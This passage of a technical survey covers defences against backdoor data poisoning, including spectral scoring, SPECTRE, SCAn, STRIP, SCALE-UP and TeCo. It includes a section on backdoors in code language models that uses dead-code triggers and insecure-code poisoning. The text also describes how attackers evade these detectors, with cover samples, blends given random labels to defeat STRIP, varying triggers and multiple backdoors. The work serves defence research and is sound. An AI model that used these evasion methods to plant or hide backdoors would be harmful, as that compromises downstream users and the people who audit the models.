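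Neither method needs a clean reference set, but both rely on assumptions about the attack. The main assumption in Spectral Signatures is the share of samples that are poisoned. If a defender assumes 1% and the true share is 5%, the method can remove at most 1.5% of the class, or 30% of the poisoned samples, even if it ranks the samples perfectly. If the defender overestimates the share, the method removes clean samples, and it does this in every class because the defender doesn't know which class is the target.

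This accounts for the sacrifice rate that Qi and colleagues measured with 150 poisoned samples. The method removes 225 images from each of the ten classes, or 2,250 in all. If 147 of them are poisoned, the other 2,103 are clean, which is 4.2% of the 50,000 clean images. The method would also remove 2,250 images from a dataset with no poisoned samples.

Activation Clustering can leave a clean class intact because its last step can judge both clusters clean. It assumes that the poisoned samples form one of the two clusters and make up less than half of the class. The size rule also needs an upper limit on the poisoned share. The silhouette rule needs a threshold, which a defender can set more reliably with some clean data for comparison.

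These settings matter in practice because defenders can download both methods ready-made in Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library that IBM started. For Spectral Signatures, the documentation for *art.defences.detector.poison* lists a default expected poison share of 33% and a default multiplier of 1.5. A user who keeps both defaults asks the tool to remove nearly half the data. For Activation Clustering, one of the two automatic rules treats the smaller cluster as poison. As the documentation describes it, that rule would flag part of every class, including clean ones.

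Some newer systems do not assume in advance what share of the samples is poisoned. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) is a defence for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data. It flags samples whose spectral scores are far above the average, so the number it removes can vary with the data, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

### Spectral scoring for models of code

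Image classifiers have a fixed list of classes and an obvious layer to inspect. Many models of source code produce a sequence of words, so they have no target class to examine separately, and it is less clear which activations represent the input. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, 2020) adapted spectral scoring to networks that read the body of a Java or Python method and predict its name. The triggers were pieces of dead code, which never runs and so doesn't change the program's behaviour, such as an instruction to print a word if a random number between 0 and 1 is negative. A fixed trigger inserts the same dead code every time, while a grammatical trigger generates a different piece for each sample.

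One direction was often too few, perhaps because changes to a program's structure affect the representation in more ways than a coloured pixel does. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi therefore used the k directions of greatest variance, v₁ to vₖ, and defined the score as

```
score(x) = √( ((R(x) − R̄)·v₁)² + … + ((R(x) − R̄)·vₖ)² )
```

The experiments used k = 10, though detection did not improve steadily as k grew. With 5% of the Java data poisoned and a single target name, the method removed at least 99.9% of the poisoned samples for one type of network, and the attack success rate fell to zero after retraining. With a grammatical trigger and 1% poisoning, it removed only 3.9% of the poisoned samples, and the attack still succeeded 97.6% of the time.

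The choice of representation could matter even more. In a second network, which reads a program as a tree, the encoder's output is a plain average over many paths through the tree. The network chooses each output word using context vectors, which are weighted combinations of the same paths. With a fixed trigger and 5% poisoning, scoring the encoder's output found 17.6% of the poisoned samples, while scoring the context vectors found 96.9%.

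Later studies of code models largely copied these settings. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested how well the settings work in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*. They backdoored models that summarise Python functions, using fixed triggers, grammatical triggers and triggers that adapt to the surrounding code, at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. For each of the nine combinations of trigger type and poisoning rate, they tried 28 configurations of the defence. These varied k from 1 to 50, took representations from one of two code models (CodeBERT or CodeT5), and removed 10% or 15% of the data.

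The usual settings were reportedly suboptimal in six of the nine scenarios. In one of those six, they had already cut attack success to zero, so better settings measurably reduced it only in the other five. The largest reduction was for grammatical triggers at 5% poisoning, where attack success after the defence fell from 100% to 4.3%. At 10% poisoning, no configuration brought attack success for the same trigger below 99%.

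The best value of k depended on the poisoning rate. At 1%, attack success after the defence averaged 10.8% with ten or more directions and 97.8% with three or fewer. The variance formula suggests this is because rare poison adds little variance, so its direction ranks below several natural ones and a small k leaves it out. At 5% and 10% poisoning, Le and colleagues recommend a small k, but the evidence is weak. The averages differed by only 6.4 and 1.5 percentage points, well within the margins of error, and attack success remained above 75% with both small and large k.

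Using this advice requires an estimate of the poisoning rate. Le and colleagues propose looking for test scores well above published ones. With 10% poisoning, scores on a standard measure of summary quality rose from 17.7 to about 26 on test data with the same share of poison, but barely changed on clean test data. A defender with a clean test set would therefore see no warning.

They also question the elimination rate as a guide to whether a defence works. Across all configurations, its rank correlation with the defence's success was 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that is clean. In two earlier experiments by Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi at 5% poisoning, the method removed about 96% and 97% of the poison, but attack success after retraining was 31.6% in the first and 2.2% in the second. For a given dataset and a fixed number of removals, the two measures always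 rank configurations in the same order, so the clean share can help only when comparing different attacks or removal budgets. Both measures also require knowing which samples are poisoned, so researchers can use them in experiments, but a defender can't use them to choose settings for a real dataset.

A smaller test used the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent language model for code. At 1% poisoning, raising k from 10 to 50 halved the attack success rate for adaptive triggers (from 25% to 12.5%) and grammatical triggers (from 100% to 50%). It made no difference for fixed triggers, which still succeeded every time. All these figures are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests they come from very few test inputs.

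Tuning cannot help much if the poison leaves no distinct signal. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, tested a related attack that isn't strictly a backdoor because it has no trigger. The attacker leaves the description of a programming task unchanged but replaces the secure code with insecure code that does the same job. In training sets of about 1,200 samples, spectral scoring achieved a best F1 score of 0.34, with an unrealistically high 20% of the data poisoned. Activation Clustering reached 0.40. One version of Activation Clustering flagged 61% of the samples in data with no poison.

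Detectors for code can also work without the suspect network's representations. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025) trains a small language model on a few clean snippets and looks for words that make code less natural, as measured by that model. Improta used Semgrep, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns, and found that it outperformed both representation methods on the poison without triggers. Its F1 score was 0.70 when 20% of the data was poisoned and 0.40 when 5% was.

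## How can detection work when poisoned samples are few or resemble clean ones?

Spectral Signatures can miss a few poisoned samples if differences among the clean images, such as pose, lighting or background, cause more variation than the poison does.

Suppose the latent representation has two activations. Clean samples have a variance of 100 on the first and 1 on the second. Poisoned samples make up 5% of the class and have the same variances, but their mean is 6 units higher on the second activation. By the formula from the previous section, the variance of the whole class is 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 6² = 2.71 on the second activation and still 100 on the first. Spectral Signatures therefore scores samples along the first activation, where poisoned and clean samples look the same. The two groups barely overlap on the second activation, where a boundary halfway between their means would put about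 99.9% of each on the correct side.

Whitening corrects the mismatch by dividing each axis by the clean samples' standard deviation, which is 10 on the first axis and 1 on the second.

| Variance | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| Clean samples | 100 | 1 |
| Whole class | 100 | 2.71 |
| Whole class, whitened by the clean covariance | 1 | 2.71 |
| Whole class, whitened by its own covariance | 1 | 1 |

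Whitening by the clean covariance makes the poison's axis the one with the greatest variance. It also brings the example closer to the conditions of Tran and colleagues' proof, which requires a gap of about 110 units before whitening and 11 after. The actual gap is 6 units in both cases, which is still too small for the proof to apply.

The last row of the table shows the difficulty. A defender doesn't know which samples are clean, and whitening the class by its own covariance removes the difference that would reveal the poisoned samples.

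### SPECTRE

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) estimates the covariance of the clean samples' representations from the contaminated class itself. Like the earlier detectors, it starts from a network trained on all the suspect data and works on the representations of one class at a time.

SPECTRE first reduces the number of dimensions by keeping only the k directions of greatest variance. It does this because the guarantee for the robust estimator in the next step requires a number of samples that grows with d²/ε², where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the poisoned share. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the representations had 4,096 dimensions. With 5% poison, the guarantee would require about 6.7 billion samples, ignoring constants and logarithms, but each class had only 5,000 clean images. The poison's direction then only has to rank among the top k directions rather than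 first.

The next step is to estimate the clean mean and covariance. An ordinary average would give poisoned samples the same weight as clean ones. The robust estimator assumes that clean samples follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and filters out samples that don't fit. It first subtracts samples from each other in pairs, which cancels the mean, and calculates the covariance of the differences. It then searches for a quadratic function of the data that varies more than it would if the data were Gaussian with that covariance. It discards the samples with the most extreme values of this function and repeats the process until it finds no such function. A similar filter estimates the mean. If the clean data are Gaussian and there are enough samples, the relative error in the covariance is at most proportional to ε log(1/ε), wherever the attacker places the poisoned samples.

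SPECTRE then whitens each projected representation h with the estimated mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂, and gives it a quantum entropy (QUE) score:

```
h̃        = Σ̂^(−1/2) (h − μ̂)
Q        = exp( α (Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1) )
score(h) = h̃ᵀ Q h̃ / trace(Q)
```

Here Σ̃ is the covariance of the whole class after whitening, and ‖Σ̃‖ is its largest variance in any direction. If the class were entirely clean, Σ̃ would be close to the identity matrix I, with a variance near 1 in every direction. The matrix Q gives more weight to directions whose variance exceeds 1, and α controls how much more.

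At α = 0, all directions count equally and the score is the squared length of h̃ divided by k. As α grows towards infinity, the score approaches (v·h̃)², where v is the top direction, which is Spectral Signatures applied to whitened data. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4. In the two-axis example, the axes then get weights of e⁰ = 1 and e⁴ ≈ 54.6, or 1.8% and 98.2% of the total. A sample at the centre of the poisoned group scores about 35, while a clean sample three standard deviations out on the first axis scores 0.16.

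Hayase and colleagues tested five values of α on three attacks. In an m-way attack, the attacker divides the poisoned samples into m groups, adds a different pixel to each group, and adds all m pixels to each test input. This spreads the poison over several directions. The table shows how many poisoned samples remained after SPECTRE removed the samples it flagged.

| Attack | Poisoned samples | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | α = ∞ |
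|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-way | 500 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
| 2-way | 250 | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| 3-way | 62 | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Scoring samples by the top direction alone and scoring them by overall length fail on different kinds of attack. With 500 poisoned samples and a single-pixel trigger, the poisoned samples varied widely in many directions, and the top direction was 36 degrees away from the line between the clean and poisoned averages. Overall length worked better on this attack. With 62 poisoned samples, the poison stood out in only one direction, and averaging over all k directions diluted that signal.

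No single value of k suited every attack either. For one clean-label attack, k could be at most 55, because the clean data had too many extreme values in the remaining directions for the robust estimator to work. A 2-way attack with 31 samples needed a k of at least 85. SPECTRE therefore tries a range of values. For each k, it removes the suspects, whitens the whole class by the covariance of the samples that remain, and calculates the average QUE score. It then keeps the k with the highest average. Across the attacks tested, this removed 98.2% of the poison on average and 87.1% in the worst case, compared with a worst case of zero when k was fixed at 20.

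The same average identifies the target class, since a poisoned class should score higher than a clean one. It identified the right class for every attack that succeeded more than 33% of the time. SPECTRE removes 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned samples, all from that class, so it discards far less clean data than Spectral Signatures. It still requires an estimate of how many samples are poisoned.

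### How few poisoned samples SPECTRE can find

The main comparison used pictures of trucks with one altered pixel, labelled as deer.

| Poisoned samples | Attack success, no defence | Removed by Spectral Signatures | Attack success afterwards | Removed by SPECTRE | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0% |
| 250 | 89.4% | 103 | 88.0% | 249 | 0.1% |
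| 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% | 122 | 0% |
| 62 | 33.1% | 0 | 51.9% | 59 | 0% |
| 31 | 7.5% | 0 | 2.3% | 30 | 0% |
| 15 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% | 0 | 0% |

The attack worked with between about 62 and 250 poisoned samples. SPECTRE stopped it in that range, but Spectral Signatures failed. With 125 poisoned samples, Spectral Signatures removed only clean images, and attack success rose. Each figure comes from a single training run, so part of that rise may be chance. Tran and colleagues, who developed Spectral Signatures, got much better results with it in most of their runs with 250 poisoned samples, so the point at which it fails must depend on details of the set-up.

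Robust estimation accounts for much of SPECTRE's advantage. In one test, the trigger was a faint wave pattern on 250 images. The method removed 2 of them without whitening, 105 when it whitened by the ordinary covariance of the class, and 248 when it used a robust estimate of the covariance. Ordinary whitening helps somewhat because rare samples far from the mean still have a large overall length, even though every direction now has the same variance.

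SPECTRE also removed every poisoned sample in all the clean-label attacks that succeeded more than 10% of the time. With 62 poisoned samples, Spectral Signatures removed none of them in any of the three clean-label attacks.

The results were less even for other pairs of classes. Hayase and colleagues tried nine, and when the attacker used 125 poisoned samples and a single pixel, SPECTRE removed at least 118 of the samples for every pair. When the attacker divided the same number of samples among three pixels, SPECTRE removed at least 108 for four pairs, 47 and 27 for two more, and at most one for the other three. In one of those three, dogs labelled as cats, it removed one poisoned sample, and the attack succeeded 66.8% of the time after retraining, compared with 53.3% without a defence. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the clean and poisoned representations had already merged at an earlier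 layer. Given these cases, the claim in the published version's abstract that SPECTRE removes backdoors completely whenever the benchmark attacks succeed is too strong.

Other researchers' tests also gave mixed results. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022), an attack with a blended trigger succeeded 93.5% of the time without a defence. SPECTRE cut that to 2.4%, and Spectral Signatures cut it to 7.3%. On a dataset with no poison, SPECTRE still removed samples, and accuracy fell from 94.1% to 92.0%.

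*Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) reports that SPECTRE removed all the *BadNets* poison and only 0.3% of the clean samples, while Spectral Signatures discarded 25.2% of the clean samples. SPECTRE removed no poison when the attack used a blended trigger, a source-specific backdoor or a trigger that varies between images. It may have picked the wrong class, since even removing samples at random from the target class would usually remove some poison.

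### Backdoors that depend on the original class

Whitening can amplify a difference that is small compared with natural variation, but an attacker can also make the difference itself smaller. In an ordinary attack, the trigger works on many classes even if all the poisoned samples came from one. In a source-specific backdoor, the trigger works only on certain classes. Tang and colleagues create one by adding cover samples, images from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, to the training data. If planes with a grey pixel are labelled "bird" and ships with the same pixel are labelled "ship", the network has to learn that the pixel means "bird" only on a plane.

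This takes few cover samples. In a test on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, poisoned images from a single source class made up 2% of the training set. With cover samples equal to 0.1% of the set, the trigger worked on 97.0% of images from the source class and only 12.1% of images from other classes. With 1% cover samples, the figures were 98.0% and 4.7%.

Cover samples also change the representations. If the trigger pixel added a large amount to the score for "bird", it would turn ships into birds too, and training penalises that. The network must therefore combine the pixel with features of planes, which it also uses to classify ordinary pictures. The pixel contributes less on its own, so poisoned samples lie closer to clean ones.

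Tang and colleagues plotted the target class along its two directions of greatest variance. The poisoned and clean samples formed separate groups in an ordinary attack but mixed together in the source-specific one. However, groups that mix along those two directions can still separate along others, as the two-axis example shows. Qi and colleagues measured separation across all the dimensions using silhouette scores. The scores were lower for a source-specific attack than for *BadNets* but well above zero, so some separation remained.

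Activation Clustering did badly on these attacks. With its threshold set to flag 95% of the target classes, it also flagged 77.5% of clean classes on GTSRB and 21.1% on CIFAR-10. Tang and colleagues write that Spectral Signatures fails too, but give no figures. In *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, Spectral Signatures removed 97.5% of the source-specific poison but also discarded 17.8% of the clean data.

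### SCAn

Tang and colleagues designed their own detector, SCAn (Statistical Contamination Analyzer), to use information from all the classes at once. It treats each representation r as the sum of two parts:

```
r = μ + e
```

The identity μ is the same for every sample in a class. The variation e differs between samples, but SCAn assumes that it has the same distribution in every class. In face recognition, for example, μ would represent the person, and e the pose, expression and lighting. People smile in much the same way, so we can use one person's photographs to help estimate how another's should vary. A class that contains poison has two identities, one for its clean samples and one for the poisoned ones.

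SCAn first uses a clean reference set to estimate two covariances, one for how identities differ between classes and one, S, for the shared variation. Neither part of a representation can be observed directly, so SCAn uses expectation maximisation. Given a guess at the covariances, it estimates the identity of each class and subtracts it from the samples to get their variations. It then recalculates the covariances from those estimates and repeats both steps until the values settle.

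The second step divides each class in the suspect data into two groups. SCAn first assigns samples to the groups at random. It then estimates an identity for each group, draws the best boundary between them given the shared variation, and reassigns the samples, repeating these three steps until the groups stop changing. In effect this is k-means on whitened data, except that the covariance used for whitening comes from clean samples of many classes.

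Finally, a likelihood-ratio test compares how well one group and two groups explain the class. Let d²(r, μ) = (r − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μ), the squared distance between a sample and an identity measured against the shared variation. The test statistic is

```
J = sum over samples of [ d²(r, μ) − d²(r, μⱼ) ]
```

where μ is the identity of the whole class and μⱼ that of the sample's own group. J is large if samples lie much closer to their group's centre than to the centre of the class.

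If SCAn splits a class of n samples correctly, J is about n × ε(1 − ε) × D², where D is the distance between the clean and poisoned identities on the same scale. For the two-axis example with 5,000 samples, this gives 5,000 × 0.0475 × 36 = 8,550. A clean class also has a positive J, because two centres always fit better than one. Cutting a bell-shaped group in half gives about 0.64 per sample, or 3,200 for 5,000 samples. If only 1% of the samples were poisoned, the correct split would give about 1,800, so SCAn would halve the clean samples instead and miss the poison. In this example, the correct split gives the larger J only when more than about 1.8% of the samples are poisoned. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) also point out in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* that the statistic depends on the poisoned share as well as on the distance.

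SCAn decides whether J is too large for a class by comparing it with the values for the other classes. After rescaling the values, it measures how far each class's value lies from the median, in units of the typical distance from the median, and flags the class if the result exceeds e² ≈ 7.39. If the values for clean classes are normally distributed, the probability of a false alarm is below one in a billion. The comparison assumes that fewer than half of the classes are targets, since otherwise the median itself would come from poisoned classes.

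### SCAn's results and its need for clean data

Tang and colleagues compared SCAn with Activation Clustering on 1,376 backdoored GTSRB networks and 320 CIFAR-10 networks for each type of attack. The table shows the share of clean classes that each method flagged when it caught 95% of the target classes.

| Dataset and attack | SCAn | Activation Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, ordinary | 0% | 0% |
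| GTSRB, source-specific | 0.15% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, source-specific | 0% | 21.1% |

SCAn also identified the target classes of source-specific backdoors in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and MegaFace, a face dataset with over 600,000 people. The target classes scored orders of magnitude higher than clean classes.

The source-specific result did not hold in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*. In that paper's tests, SCAn removed 99.2% of the *BadNets* poison but none of the source-specific poison, even with the threshold lowered from e² to e. The difference may be due to rarer poison, which gives a smaller J. SPECTRE removed so little data in the same comparison that the poisoning rate was apparently below the 2% in Tang and colleagues' GTSRB tests. The networks and triggers could also matter. SCAn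 did better in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, where it cut the success of the blended trigger from 93.5% to 7.1%.

Unlike SPECTRE, SCAn doesn't require the number of poisoned samples, but it does require a clean reference set. In experiments on different datasets and triggers, Tang and colleagues used clean data equal to 10% of the dataset, and found that 0.3% was still enough to tell the target class from the others. The reference set can be so small because all classes contribute to the same estimate of S. It doesn't have to be perfectly clean, as the method worked until more than 17% of the reference images in each class were contaminated.

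An attacker can increase the amount of reference data SCAn needs by planting several backdoors. With a reference set of 1%, SCAn began to miss target classes once there were eight triggers, each with its own target. It needed a reference set of 18% to catch 21 targets among the 43 GTSRB classes. Such an attack is also easier to notice in other ways. When more than half of the ImageNet classes were targets, accuracy on clean images fell from 76.3% to 71.1% and attack success fell from 99.3% to 58.4%.

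SCAn can also screen inputs one at a time by adding each to its predicted class and repeating the split. It needs about 50 triggered inputs before it becomes reliable, so the first few dozen attacks would go undetected. Ma and colleagues measured 13.6 seconds per image for this procedure, compared with 0.04 seconds for STRIP.

### Do the assumptions hold?

Both methods model clean representations as Gaussian. Ma and colleagues tested this assumption with the Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard check for normality, and about 60% of the features failed at the 95% confidence level. If all of them had been Gaussian, about 5% would have failed. The test doesn't measure how far the data depart from a normal distribution, and with many samples, features can fail it even when the departure is harmless.

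*Preactivation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* reports a more favourable result for single neurons. In the networks it examines, the input to a neuron's activation function is roughly Gaussian on clean data. For a typical backdoor neuron, the inputs from clean and poisoned data together look like a mixture of two Gaussians, which is close to what SCAn assumes for a whole class. This may be compatible with the earlier finding, because an activation function can distort a Gaussian input. A common one replaces negative values with zero. The full representation might also not be Gaussian even if every neuron were Gaussian on its own.

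How far representations depart from a Gaussian distribution varies between networks. In *Mahalanobis++*, a study of how to recognise unfamiliar inputs, Müller and Hein (2025) examined ordinary image classifiers. The representations in SwinV2 and DeiT3 had far more extreme values than a Gaussian distribution would, while those in a vision transformer trained with carefully chosen data augmentation and regularisation were close to Gaussian.

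Müller and Hein also measured how much each class's variance differs from the average over all classes, which is relevant to SCAn's assumption that classes share the same variation. Their results, converted from squared to ordinary deviations, mean that a class typically differs from the shared variance by about 50% in SwinV2 and DeiT3, and by 22% in the third network. Dividing every representation by its length reduced the difference in SwinV2 and DeiT3 to between 35% and 39%. They tested this correction only on unfamiliar inputs, so it might not help with backdoors.

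Extreme values could cause errors in SPECTRE's robust estimator, which treats samples that don't fit a Gaussian as contamination. If it discards unusual but clean images, it will underestimate the clean variance in the directions where they are extreme, and those images will then get high scores. This problem limited one clean-label attack to 55 directions.

SCAn works less well when some clean classes vary more than average. In the two-axis example, a clean class with twice the shared variance along one direction would have a J of about 6,400, closer to the poisoned class's 8,550 than to an ordinary clean class's 3,200. Tang and colleagues saw a mild form of this in MegaFace, where people with both baby and adult photographs scored higher than other clean classes but still well below the target classes. They present SCAn as a method for tasks such as recognising faces and traffic signs,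 where all classes plausibly vary alike. This is less obvious for classes as different as ships and cats, but SCAn also worked on CIFAR-10, which includes both.

SCAn also detects only a difference between averages. If the clean and poisoned samples have the same mean, D is zero and the correct split adds nothing to J, however differently the two groups vary. Ma and colleagues argue that triggers generated separately for each image come close to this. In their tests, SCAn's F1 score for identifying target classes was 96.2% with fixed triggers and 36.9% with image-specific ones on GTSRB, and 91.4% and 47.1% on CIFAR-10. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* reports that SCAn removed 84.8% of the poison from an attack with varying triggers, so the weakness isn't universal. The paper also introduced attacks designed to defeat both SPECTRE and SCAn.

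A fixed pattern can evade SCAn too. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a clean-label attack whose target class scored 0.48 on CIFAR-10 and 0.31 on a set of 100 ImageNet classes, far below the detection threshold of 7.39. Many clean classes would lie further from the median than these target classes did.

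## How can a triggered input be caught at inference time?

Once a network is in use, inputs arrive one at a time, and the defender must judge each one before anyone relies on the prediction. Clustering and spectral methods look for a group of poisoned samples among thousands of others, but a single triggered input doesn't form a group. This is why SCAn needs about 50 triggered inputs before it becomes reliable.

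Other parts of the task are easier. A defender with a clean reference set can directly measure how clean samples behave, whereas SPECTRE has to estimate this from contaminated data. The defender also knows to examine the predicted class, because a successful trigger makes the model predict the target class.

The defender can also use clean data to set the threshold. For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the score that 1% of clean inputs exceed. This doesn't show what share of triggered inputs the detector will catch, and even 1% may mean too many false alarms if triggered inputs are rare.

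| Method | What it does | What the defender must see | Clean images | Needs latent separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Overlays other images on the input | Class probabilities | Yes | No |
| SCALE-UP | Brightens the input | Predicted label | Optional | No |
| TeCo | Corrupts the input in 15 ways | Predicted label | No | No |
| Beatrix | Compares products of activations with those of clean samples | Activations at one layer | Yes | Yes, at that layer |
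| TED | Finds the input's nearest clean samples at each layer | Activations at many layers | Yes | Yes, at one or more layers |

### STRIP: overlaying other images

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, built their detector around triggers that work on any picture. If such a trigger makes the network classify every image as a bird, it should still do so when a second image partly covers the first. STRIP blends copies of the input with N different images from the clean reference set. The network classifies every blend, and STRIP averages the entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

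```
Hₙ = − Σᵢ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ           (entropy of the n-th blend)
H  = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N) / N    (average over all blends)
```

Here yᵢ is the probability that the network gives to class i. The entropy is 0 if one class gets all the probability. With ten classes, it can be at most log₂ 10, or about 3.32. STRIP flags the input if H is at or below the threshold.

Suppose the input is a picture of a ship, with or without a trigger whose target class is "bird", and STRIP makes three blends.

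| Blended with | Clean ship | Entropy | Ship with trigger | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 60% ship, 40% cat | 0.97 | 99% bird, 1% cat | 0.08 |
| Truck | 50% ship, 50% truck | 1.00 | 99.9% bird, 0.1% truck | 0.01 |
| Deer | 10% ship, 90% deer | 0.47 | 100% bird | 0 |
| Average | | 0.81 | | 0.03 |

In one of Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, a threshold of 0.28 gave a 1% false positive rate. At that threshold, STRIP would pass the clean ship and flag the triggered one.

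STRIP's entropy formula measures how uncertain each prediction is, not how much the predictions differ between blends. If the network classified blends of a clean ship image as a cat, a truck and a deer with complete confidence, every entropy would be 0 and STRIP would flag the ship image. The method therefore relies on blends of clean images being ambiguous. They seem to be less ambiguous on MNIST, where clean inputs averaged about 0.19 bits of entropy, than on CIFAR-10, where they averaged about 1 bit.

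Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered inputs for each trigger, making 100 blends of each input. At a false positive rate of 1%, STRIP missed 1.85% of MNIST digits with a small square trigger. It missed no inputs with a heart-shaped trigger on MNIST, either of the two triggers tested on CIFAR-10, or the one tested on GTSRB. The abstract's figure of less than 1% missed is true on average but not for every trigger. Raising the false positive rate to 3% reduced the misses for the square trigger to 0.75%.

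The threshold is set by fitting a normal distribution to the entropies of clean inputs. For the square trigger, the distribution had a mean of 0.196 and a standard deviation of 0.074. A false positive rate below about 0.4% would therefore require a negative threshold, but entropy is never negative.

The trigger's size and transparency had little effect on STRIP's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, STRIP made no errors with a semi-transparent cartoon covering the whole image. With a small trigger at 90% transparency, it missed 0.1% of triggered inputs at a false positive rate of 0.5%. Ten blends were enough on GTSRB, where the check added 6.1 milliseconds to a 4.6-millisecond prediction.

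STRIP relies on the trigger outweighing everything else in the picture. It can work even if triggered inputs lie among real birds in the latent representation, as long as the network still classifies their blends with other images as birds. A source-specific backdoor may stop working after blending, because the other image can obscure the features of the original class. Gao and colleagues planted one in CIFAR-10 and found that clean and triggered inputs still had different entropy distributions. However, they concluded that a defender would need examples of triggered inputs to exploit the difference, and they list these backdoors as a limitation of STRIP.

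Triggers generated for individual images can also fail to dominate the prediction, because blending changes the image that the trigger was made for. In tests by Ma and colleagues, STRIP's F1 score was about 92% with fixed triggers on GTSRB and CIFAR-10, but below 30% with image-specific ones.

An attacker who knows about STRIP can train the network to make uncertain predictions on blended images. Gao and colleagues blended each poisoned sample with ten clean images, gave the blends random labels and added them to the training data. Clean and triggered inputs then had similar entropies, so STRIP could no longer pick out the triggered ones, and the attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time. But the entropy of clean inputs rose above 3 bits, close to the maximum, so a defender who checked the reference set would notice that something was wrong with the model.

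### SCALE-UP: brightening the input

STRIP needs the probability of every class, but an online service may return only a label. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, designed a detector for this case. It multiplies all pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, cuts them off at the maximum brightness, and counts how often the label stays the same:

```
SPC(x) = (number of brightened copies with the same label as x) / 5
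```

SCALE-UP flags an input if its scaled prediction consistency (SPC), the fraction of brightened copies that keep the original label, is above a threshold. A picture of a ship that keeps its label at 3 and 5 times the brightness but loses it at 7, 9 and 11 has an SPC of 0.4. A triggered picture that remains a "bird" at every brightness scores 1. Five copies allow only six possible scores, so the defender has little room to adjust the threshold. A clean picture that keeps its label at every brightness also scores 1.

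Clean images from some classes keep their predicted labels more easily than those from others. A second version of SCALE-UP corrects for this using the mean and spread of clean images' scores in the predicted class. In tests by Guo and colleagues, using 100 clean images per class raised the average AUROC across six attacks only slightly, from 0.928 to 0.933 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.905 to 0.909 on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small pictures in 200 classes.

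SCALE-UP improved most over STRIP on attacks without a fixed patch. For WaNet, which warps the whole image, the version without clean data had an AUROC of 0.918 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.475 for STRIP. For ISSBA, which uses image-specific triggers, the figures were 0.945 and 0.498. SCALE-UP's lowest AUROC was 0.816, on a clean-label attack with a pattern spread over the whole image. The check slowed prediction by only about 5% because the network can process the copies together.

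It is less clear why the method works. Guo and colleagues prove that a triggered image keeps the target label when brightened, but only for a simplified model and as the number of poisoned samples approaches the number of clean ones. Attackers usually poison a few per cent of the data or less.

SCALE-UP relies on the trigger continuing to work as the picture gets brighter. At 11 times the brightness, any pixel above 9% of the maximum becomes fully bright, so a grey trigger on a light background could disappear. A source-specific backdoor may also fail if brightening washes out the features of the original class.

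An attacker who controls training can remove the property. Guo and colleagues trained a network to give brightened triggered images their original labels, and detection AUROC fell to 0.467. However, this training also let a small amount of random noise stop many triggered inputs from being classified as the target class.

### TeCo: corrupting the input

*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that a backdoored network's predictions on triggered images withstand some kinds of corruption much better than others. Its predictions on clean images change at more similar levels of corruption. The paper's detector, TeCo, applies 15 standard corruptions, such as Gaussian noise, to an input at severities from 1 to 5. For each corruption, it records the lowest severity that changes the predicted label, or 6 if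 none does. The input's score is the standard deviation of these numbers.

With five corruptions, the records might look like this:

| Input | Severity at which the label changes | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3, 3, 4, 3, 2 | 3 | 0.63 |
| Triggered | 6, 6, 1, 6, 1 | 4 | 2.45 |

TeCo flags inputs whose records have a high standard deviation. It relies on the trigger surviving some corruptions but not others, while STRIP and SCALE-UP rely on the trigger surviving. A trigger that withstood every corruption at every severity would be ideal for STRIP, but TeCo would not flag it, because every record would be 6 and the standard deviation would be 0.

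Liu and colleagues tested TeCo against seven attacks, none of them source-specific. They used five datasets, with two types of network for each, and poisoned 10% of the training data. TeCo's average AUROC was 0.943, and it worked on fixed, image-specific and nearly invisible triggers. Its lowest AUROC was 0.682, for *BadNets* on a small network trained on CIFAR-10.

TeCo needs no clean images to calculate a score, but without them the defender has to guess the threshold. With a fixed threshold of 1, average accuracy was about 79%, and it fell to 65% for one type of network on Tiny ImageNet. The method also requires up to 75 extra predictions per input, though Liu and colleagues found that it still worked reasonably well with fewer levels of corruption severity.

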